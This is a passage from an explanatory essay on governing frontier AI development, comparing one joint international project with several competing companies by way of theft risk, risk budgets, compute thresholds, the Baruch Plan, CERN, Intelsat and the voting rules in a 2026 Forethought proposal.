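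People also disagree about whether a joint project would reduce the risk of theft. One project has fewer security systems to defend and could afford better ones, but it would also attract more determined spies. A commenter in the online discussion supposed that a thief has a 50 percent chance of success against one project, or 33 percent against each of three because the thief's effort is divided. The chance of at least one theft from the three is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. By the same arithmetic, three projects are safer only if the chance for each is below 21 percent. However, a thief who succeeds against a joint project gets the most advanced model in the world.

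Forethought also expects competition to encourage some safety work, because it expects companies to check rivals' systems and publish research to look responsible. Critics in the discussion had seen little of this. Forethought stresses that its conclusion could be wrong, for instance if governments cannot regulate several companies well or if the danger from AI itself is much greater than it assumes.

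Closing the existing firms would be expensive. Under grandfathering, they would hold 100 units, worth $12 billion a year at the earlier price. Closing them would also leave their 2 billion users dependent on a single supplier, and every user would lose access at once if the project had to shut down to fix a serious flaw. A joint project could compensate shareholders with equity, but State X would still lose control of its leading companies.

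### The Baruch Plan and CERN

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority's controls were working, and no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began and refused to give up its veto. That December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

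The failure shows how hard it is to agree on who gives up an advantage first. X would likewise want inspectors in Y before handing over its best models, and Y would want those models before it stopped trying to catch up. Exchanging smaller concessions in stages might help. But one failure at the start of the Cold War does not show that such a project is impossible, because the Soviet Union already had a bomb programme and saw the United Nations as dominated by its rival, so it might have rejected almost any plan.

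CERN shows that states can jointly finance and run a demanding laboratory for more than 70 years, but not that they would accept a monopoly, since an American laboratory competed with CERN for decades. Unlike frontier AI, particle physics also has little immediate commercial or military value. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas a frontier AI laboratory might have to keep its most dangerous results secret.

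Intelsat is better evidence that states will share a valuable technology. Its members reached agreement two years after the American law that authorised negotiations, and its satellites covered every continent by 1969. But the Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, and domestic and regional competitors followed. Forethought treats these rivals as later developments in a successful project. Under a risk budget they would be failures, because every rival outside the project adds risk that the project's members cannot control.

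American policy in autumn 2026 was moving away from a joint project. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties, as Gan notes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also refused to combine AI efforts with China, even on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

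### Between one project and many

A joint project could do only the most dangerous work and leave the rest to companies. Baruch's proposed authority would similarly have licensed others to do safer nuclear work. Forethought suggests a project that only trains models and tests them for safety. Private companies would then get access to models close to the project's best, which they could adapt and use to sell services.

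Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a frontier model creates 60 units of risk however people use it. Four separate models would create 240 units, and the budget could not cover even two of the models. If A, B, C and D shared one model, 40 units would remain to cover the services they sell. An equal division would give each of them 10, which is all that D wants. Dividing the 40 units would still require a rule, but no company would have to fit its own frontier model within its share. The main drawback is that a flaw in the shared model would affect every company's service.

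Another approach is to reserve AI training above a computing threshold for the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues would set the threshold at 10²⁴ operations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets it a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, and would let outsiders cross it only with permission and proof that their AI cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The lower threshold would stop most of today's frontier companies from training new models, but many could continue under the higher one. As with exempt small developers, the regulator would first have to subtract the risk from companies that continue from the 100 units.

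Companies could also keep their own projects and combine only their safety research, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes. This would spread good methods without closing any firm, but the companies would still race to build better models.

### Votes and profits

Intelsat based votes on use of the system, which initially gave the United States 60.1 percent. Important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the United States' share of the votes at 40 percent.

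Forethought's 2026 proposal adapts this system. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, eight allied founding members would share 15 percent, and all countries that follow the rules would share 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

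The supermajority rule could constrain the United States less than it appears to. Companies' equity would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the rules counted only voting equity, the United States would hold at least 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Its power over major decisions would then be limited only by the requirement that the founding members agree, which the proposal's draft treaty omits. The proposal also relies on physical checks. Each founding government could shut down the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt its models unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

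Forethought calls its founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks nothing fairer may be feasible. In the worked case, Z would share in the 10 percent reserve, which the proposal distributes half equally among countries and half by population. If the project earned $12 billion a year, Z would receive about 5.5 percent of the reserve, or 11 cents per person. Dividing all the profits by population would give each person $1.50, the same as under the risk auction.

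A treaty could set separate voting rules for money and risk. Investors could have most of the votes on budgets and contracts, while the population-weighted vote discussed earlier could be used to decide whether the project may train a more dangerous model. That would give Z a veto over the most important decisions.

A veto matters because a joint project need not be cautious. The consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would advance only after proving its systems safe. The project Forethought proposes would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain enough of a lead to pause later. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Under a ceiling of 100 units, the larger runs could go ahead only if the project showed that they fit.
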